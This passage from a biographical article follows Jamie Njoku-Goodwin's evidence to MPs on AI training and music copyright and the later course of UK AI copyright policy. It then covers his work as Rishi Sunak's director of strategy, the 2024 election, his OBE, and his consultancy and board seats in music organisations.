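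Clark finally asked about a call by Elon Musk and others to pause the training of AI. Njoku-Goodwin said it was not "as simple as just pressing the pause button". He said people would have thought it mad to pause the internet 20 years earlier, given all the good that came from it. He thought some uses of AI should probably develop more slowly, but did not say which. Earlier, he had also used the internet as a warning, because Parliament was still trying to fix online safety problems it had failed to deal with at the start.

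### The MPs' objections

Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP and member of the Musicians' Union, asked how Ed Sheeran and his co-writer Amy Wadge, who had learned from old songs, differed from an AI system trained on old music. "The former have souls," Njoku-Goodwin replied, admitting that this was flippant. He said that people bring their culture and their view of the world to a song, whereas AI produces "a very clever mash-up", sometimes of 10,000 works.

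Aaron Bell, a Conservative, thought this sounded "like special pleading". He had a point, because a difference in creativity does not explain why one kind of learning needs a licence and the other does not. A better answer is that copyright law restricts copying. A developer usually has to copy a recording to train a system on it, while a songwriter can learn from it by listening.

Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, described a case without that copying. A company would pay musicians to record every note on every instrument, then tell an AI system what goes into a Beatles song and ask for new ones. Stringer said this might put musicians out of work, but asked what the company would have stolen. Njoku-Goodwin accepted that this raised a legal question about what counts as copying, then asked why anyone would train a system on a work if they did not intend to take something from it. That did not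 answer Stringer, because his hypothetical company had paid for all its recordings. Bosher later told the committee that copyright does not protect ideas, a genre or the sound of a voice. Njoku-Goodwin's licensing system could therefore stop a company from copying Beatles records without permission, but not from imitating their style by other means.

In the same answer he misstated the law. He said that "it is necessary to show intention" to prove copying and that nobody could be sued for copying by accident, though he added that the lawyers on the next panel would know more. According to the government's 2026 account of the law, anyone who copies a protected work in Britain without a licence or an exception infringes copyright. Knowledge matters for "secondary" infringement, such as importing or dealing in copies that a person knows, or has reason to believe, are unlawful. Bosher also told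 MPs that "not knowing is not a defence", though she was talking about start-ups unaware of copyright law.

He may have been thinking of coincidence, since someone who independently writes a tune like an existing one has not copied it. But the mistake hurt the case he was making for musicians, because requiring proof of intention would give AI companies a defence they don't have under the actual rule.

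Bell asked whether all 10,000 or 100,000 people whose work had gone into a system should get a share when it produced an ordinary pop song that sounded like nobody in particular. Njoku-Goodwin said that commercial agreements would settle this, and that people would want different terms. Bell then suggested that developers could find enough music out of copyright or signed away by artists, and that a minor artist would gain nothing by refusing. Njoku-Goodwin asked why, in that case, anyone needed an exception.

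That was a good reply to the idea that developers could manage without licensed music, but it did not show Bell what a minor artist could expect to earn. Payments across a large collection are possible. Getty Images told the government that it allocates a share of its AI licensing fees to all the content it licenses. But the Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents creators in several fields, said that few deals had benefited individuals and that any payments would be very small.

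### His view that AI cannot create

Njoku-Goodwin told the committee that "AI does not create" and only recombines what people have already made. He said it would never have come up with *The Rite of Spring* or put an operatic section in the middle of a pop song, as Queen did in "Bohemian Rhapsody". Bell was not so sure. When Stringer asked whether AI could only produce mash-ups, Njoku-Goodwin said only that this was his understanding.

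This was an opinion about the technology of 2023, and the word "mash-up" was misleading even then, because a mash-up joins pieces of existing recordings. A model adjusts its internal settings as it processes each training example, then generates new material from the patterns it has learned. Models can still memorise works, and a Munich court held that song lyrics produced by one of OpenAI's models were evidence that the model had memorised them.

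He also doubted that AI music had much point, joking that he had never heard a song and wished it had less humanity in it. AI music has since found listeners. Bird & Bird's *Sound check the future of music* describes Breaking Rust, a fully AI-generated country act that topped Spotify's US Viral 50 in November 2025. Its song "Walk My Walk" also led Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart for three weeks. The song's success shows that AI music can compete with human musicians for listeners and sales, though not that AI can break with musical convention as Stravinsky did. This strengthened his case for licensing but weakened his doubts about demand.

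### The code of practice and the opt-out plan

After dropping the 2022 exception, the government planned a voluntary code of practice on AI and copyright. Linklaters' *UK fails to agree AI copyright code of practice* says the code was meant to make mining licences more available. Njoku-Goodwin told MPs he was sure the two industries would "come to some sort of solution", as music had done with film, television and games.

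The talks began in June 2023. In February 2024, after he had left UK Music for No 10, the government said that the working group could not agree on an effective code, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright or AI code*. He had underestimated the disagreement. Film and games companies had generally accepted that they needed a licence and argued about its terms, but many AI developers disputed that they needed one.

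In December 2024 the new Labour government proposed another broad exception, this time with an opt-out. Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had formally reserved the rights. This reversed the arrangement Njoku-Goodwin had defended, in which developers had to ask first. Owners also could not easily check whether developers had respected their opt-out if they did not know which systems were using their work.

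The government received 11,520 responses. Tom Kiehl, Njoku-Goodwin's successor at UK Music, said that only 3% backed the government's preferred plan (Record of the Day, *UK Music Chief Executive response to Government AI & Copyright Statement*). Most responses reflected the views of creators and rights holders, and many used template letters, so the figure does not measure public opinion. But some AI companies and researchers also disliked the plan, because they thought it was more restrictive than the rules in other countries.

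In its report of 18 March 2026, the government said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, but it did not rule out other exceptions. Two months later it said it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. The law Njoku-Goodwin defended has therefore survived two attempts to loosen it, though he had left UK Music before the second.

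He has had less success with record keeping. UK Music's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* still calls for a law requiring developers to keep records detailed enough for owners to identify individual works. The organisation also wants stronger enforcement and compulsory labels on music generated wholly by AI. The government has so far promised to work on best practice, and repeated this in August 2026 in its response to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*. In October the chair of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked, in *AI and copyright* (2026), which minister was now responsible for the subject and when the government would start its consultation on AI copies of people's voices and images, which it had planned for that summer.

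### Licensing since 2023

Njoku-Goodwin's forecast that licensing would emerge has proved partly right. In its March 2026 report the government said the licensing market was growing. Several respondents from the creative industries had given it examples of licensing, including some by record labels. The government decided not to intervene for now, so it did not introduce a compulsory licence. Complete Music Update's *BPI sets out transparency and sovereignty demands to secure "AI licensing boom"* (2026) reports that in May the BPI, the record labels' trade body, said Britain was "on the cusp of an AI licensing boom". The BPI was lobbying for transparency rules at the time, and the boom it described had not yet happened.

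Licensing has also grown alongside lawsuits, rather than through the friendly conversations he described to MPs. In March 2026 the music company BMG sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for allegedly training on song lyrics without permission. Universal Music Publishing, Concord and ABKCO had already brought similar claims. AI companies such as Anthropic argue that training is fair use under American law. If they win, developers would have less reason to pay for licences.

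Most of the reported deals, in music and elsewhere, are between large rights holders and large AI developers. He had defended licensing as a matter of individual choice, but individual musicians have much less bargaining power than the companies making these deals.

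## Downing Street and later positions

### Leaving UK Music

On 31 August 2023 UK Music announced that Njoku-Goodwin was leaving to become Rishi Sunak's director of strategy. Neither he nor Tom Watson, UK Music's chair, said much publicly about why. Njoku-Goodwin said it had been a privilege to represent the industry, which was now "in much better shape" to face the future. Watson, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, praised him warmly, even though he was going to work for a Conservative Prime Minister who would soon have to fight Labour at an election. Watson called him "a stellar success", said it was no surprise that Sunak wanted to hire him, and thanked him for his friendship and his "very impressive piano playing".

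Several of UK Music's members hoped he would support them from inside government. In tributes that Music Week published, the Ivors Academy looked forward to working with him to keep music "central to the government's future strategy", and the Music Producers Guild expected "a valuable ally at the very heart of government". Complete Music Update joked that the job might mainly involve "directing an exit strategy", and that he would again deal with people who were supposedly on the same side but often disagreed.

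Njoku-Goodwin's deputy, Tom Kiehl, took over as interim chief executive, as he had in 2020. UK Music confirmed him in the post on 25 June 2024, after more than 130 people applied, according to Music Week's *UK Music appoints Tom Kiehl as chief executive*. Kiehl had joined the organisation in 2012 as director of public affairs, after 11 years working for the Liberal Democrat whips in Parliament. Complete Music Update's *UK Music names Tom Kiehl as new CEO* (2024) suggested that Njoku-Goodwin might regret leaving, since Sunak looked almost certain to lose the election the following week.

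### What the director of strategy did

Njoku-Goodwin's appointment was part of wider personnel changes. Sunak reshuffled a few ministers on the same day, making Grant Shapps Defence Secretary and Claire Coutinho Energy Secretary. Sunak's director of communications, Amber de Botton, resigned, and her deputy, Nerissa Chesterfield, replaced her. Sunak also hired Adam Atashzai, who had worked for David Cameron, to make the No 10 operation more political.

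The journalist Katy Balls wrote in *Inside the No. 10 shake-up* that the job was to help shape a long-term story about what the government was for, rather than to deal with each day's news. Njoku-Goodwin had previously spent much of his time as Hancock's media adviser on the next day's headlines.

He was a special adviser, as he had been under Hancock, but a more senior one. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2024* (2024) lists 45 advisers working for the Prime Minister on 31 March 2024. Njoku-Goodwin was one of 11 in the top pay band, earning between £125,000 and £129,999. Only Chesterfield, chief of staff Liam Booth-Smith and deputy chief of staff Will Tanner earned more.

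Njoku-Goodwin had never worked for Sunak before. During the pandemic he had worked for Hancock, who often clashed over lockdown with Sunak, then Chancellor. Balls reported that Njoku-Goodwin was nevertheless close to Sunak's team, particularly Booth-Smith. Earlier in 2023 the *Daily Telegraph* had published many of his private messages to Hancock, including some attacking Dominic Cummings, according to The Independent's *UK Music chief Jamie Njoku-Goodwin appointed as PM's director of strategy*.

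The Wikipedia article *Jamie Njoku-Goodwin* dates his Covid Inquiry witness statement to 13 September 2023, two weeks after the announcement. The Inquiry was examining decisions that Sunak, his new employer, had helped to make as Chancellor, so Njoku-Goodwin had a reason to be careful about what he wrote. He still defended the 2020 restrictions that Hancock had favoured, and did not simply take Sunak's side of the old argument.

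### His recusal from music policy

The music bodies that hoped for an ally at No 10 were probably disappointed. In its list of special advisers' interests for the year to March 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) recorded that Njoku-Goodwin was "recused from policy matters affecting the UK music industry". The Cabinet Office (2025) recorded the same restriction for the rest of his time at No 10.

This was a sensible precaution, because he had spent three years lobbying ministers for the industry and several of the disputes were still open. For example, the talks on a code of practice for AI and copyright broke down while he was at No 10. There is no public record of his handling AI or copyright there.

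The Cabinet Office also listed his seats on the boards of the London Philharmonic Orchestra and Britten Pears Arts, a music charity, but attached no separate restriction to either. By contrast, it required his colleague Franck Petitgas, a trustee of several arts organisations, to stay out of all arts policy and any discussions about government funding for those organisations. Njoku-Goodwin's recusal may have had a similar effect if "the UK music industry", a phrase the Cabinet Office did not define, included orchestras and charities.

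### Sunak's changing message

Sunak was in a weak position when Njoku-Goodwin arrived. In September 2023 The New Statesman (2023) reported that the Conservatives were on course to lose nearly 200 seats. Sunak had made five promises at the start of the year, and his team hoped that keeping them by its end would rebuild his credibility, so that voters might listen to a plan for the next five years.

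In October Sunak changed his approach, using his speech to the Conservative conference to present himself as the candidate of change. He criticised 30 years of British politics and cancelled the section of the HS2 railway between Birmingham and Manchester. The Conversation's *Rishi Sunak packages U-turns as challenges to consensus politics* put the Conservatives 15 to 20 points behind Labour at the time, with Sunak about as unpopular as Boris Johnson had been at his lowest.

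The Institute for Government's *Will the electorate believe in Rishi Sunak's magical thinking?* pointed out that all Sunak's priorities before that speech had been short-term. The think tank was not sure that cancelling the railway was long-term thinking, because the government might just have wanted more room within its borrowing rules. It argued that the claim to long-term thinking would not be credible if ministers spent the savings on tax cuts.

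Sunak kept up the message of change for about three months. He had used the word "change" 30 times in his speech, according to HuffPost UK's *Rishi Sunak Warms Of 'Square One' With Keir Starmer*, but in January 2024 he began urging voters to "stick with the plan" and not let Labour take the country "back to square one". A Conservative source called this an "evolution" in his thinking, but it looks more like a reversal, because a candidate who says the political system has failed for 30 years cannot easily ask voters to carry on as they are.

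It is unclear how much of either message was Njoku-Goodwin's. The October speech emphasised long-term decisions, which fits the job that Balls described, and Njoku-Goodwin had been in post for about a month when Sunak gave it. The January message followed methods associated with Lynton Crosby, for whose firm Njoku-Goodwin had once worked. But many people in the party knew those methods, because Crosby had run the Conservatives' winning campaign in 2015. Neither connection shows that Njoku-Goodwin wrote or recommended anything. A director of strategy would normally be involved in such decisions, but he might have argued for or against them.

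### The 2024 general election

Njoku-Goodwin left his government post in May 2024, the month Sunak called the election. Special advisers must resign before working on an election campaign, and many of his No 10 colleagues also left that month. *Jamie Njoku-Goodwin* places him in the Conservative campaign, citing a *Daily Telegraph* article of 30 May about the party leaders' campaign teams, but does not describe what he did.

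The campaign went badly. *A Losing Bet* (2025), an academic account of the national campaign, identifies "strategic blunders" and discusses Sunak's decision to call the election early. It is not known what Njoku-Goodwin advised on that decision. The account also covers two episodes that damaged Sunak: he left the 80th anniversary commemorations of D-Day in France before they had finished, and it then emerged that people connected to the party had bet on the date of the election.

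On 4 July the Conservatives won 121 seats, down from 365 in 2019. Labour won a majority of 174, which Griffiths notes was just short of Tony Blair's 179 in 1997. PoliticsHome's *Mel Stride Says He Will "Completely Overhaul" Tory Campaign Machine* called it the Conservatives' worst defeat in history. Stride, one of the party's main spokespeople during the campaign, blamed its headquarters for being "outdated, over-centralised" and "not fit for purpose".

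The Conservatives lost even more than the nearly 200 seats forecast the previous September. Whatever strategy Njoku-Goodwin helped to develop did not rescue the party. But judging him mainly on the result would be unfair, because the Conservatives were already far behind when he joined and he had less than nine months in the job. It would be better to judge him on what he advised and whether Sunak listened, but the public evidence does not establish either.

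### The OBE

Njoku-Goodwin became an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) in Sunak's resignation honours, announced on 11 April 2025. The UK Government's *Resignation Honours List 2025* (2025) gives the reason as "political and public service" and describes him as a former special adviser to the Prime Minister.

Many of Sunak's other aides received honours on the same day. Civil Service World's *Latest civil service & public affairs moves* shows that Chesterfield, Tanner and three others from No 10 became CBEs, one rank higher. Daisy Cooper, the Liberal Democrats' deputy leader, called the list "an ID parade of political flunkies" in her party's *Sunak honours list* (2025), but did not name Njoku-Goodwin. His honour shows that Sunak valued his work, but a resignation honour is a weak guide to how well someone did a job, because the outgoing Prime Minister chooses whom to nominate.

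### Consultancy

Njoku-Goodwin now works as a consultant. The London Philharmonic Orchestra's *Jamie Njoku-Goodwin OBE* calls him "an experienced strategic and corporate consultant", and the Royal College of Music's *Governance & organisation* describes him as a "political strategist, commentator and former music industry executive". Neither names an employer, a client or an outlet for his commentary.

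Official advice on jobs after government can sometimes fill this kind of gap. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and senior officials on new work that might conflict with their old posts, and published its letters. ACOBA's *Corley, Aidan* covers a No 10 colleague in the same pay band who joined Cleo AI. The Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck* covers Petitgas's move to the investment firm Blackstone.

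ACOBA appears to have published no letter for Njoku-Goodwin. This reveals little about his work, because ACOBA normally published its advice only once someone had taken up a job or announced it. Departments also handled some special advisers' cases themselves, as ACOBA's *Advice Letter* to Laurence Mann, a former adviser to David Cameron, mentions.

### Board and council seats

His unpaid work is much better documented. He sits on the boards of four music organisations, at least three of which he joined before going to No 10:

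| Organisation | What it does | When he joined | Before No 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britten Pears Arts | Music charity founded on the work of Benjamin Britten and Peter Pears | 20 January 2021 | Yes |
| Royal College of Music | Conservatoire in London | 1 June 2021 | Yes |
| London Philharmonic Orchestra | Symphony orchestra | Exact date unknown; on the board by August 2023 | Yes |
| ABRSM | Music exam board | Exact date unknown; on the board by September 2025 | Probably not |

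The first two dates come from the Charity Commission's register entries, *Trustees Britten Pears Arts* and *Trustees THE ROYAL COLLEGE OF MUSIC*. He sits on the college's governing body, the Council. He was already on the London Philharmonic's advisory board when UK Music hired him in 2020.

The ABRSM seat is harder to date. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ASSOCIATED BOARD OF THE ROYAL SCHOOLS OF MUSIC* does not include him, but it seems outdated, because it still includes a trustee who left in 2025. Music Week did not list ABRSM among his positions when he left UK Music. In June 2025 the board was looking for two new independent trustees, and ABRSM's *Trustee vacancies* describes a voluntary role taking about six days a year. He may have filled one of those vacancies, but this is only a guess based on the timing.

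He has also held several public appointments connected with the arts. He served on the National Council of Arts Council England, which distributes public money to the arts, and was still a member when he left UK Music. He sat on the Creative Industries Council, where ministers meet representatives of creative businesses, and on the expert panel for the UK City of Culture 2025 competition. He helped to advise on the National Plan for Music Education and later joined the board that monitored it.

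These bodies draw their members from a small group of people. Baroness Fleet, a former editor of the *Evening Standard*, chaired both the advisory panel and the monitoring board for the music education plan. She also served on Arts Council England's National Council, sits on the Royal College of Music's Council, and was an ABRSM trustee until 2025. Njoku-Goodwin has sat on all five. He does not appear to have taken on another public post in 2026.
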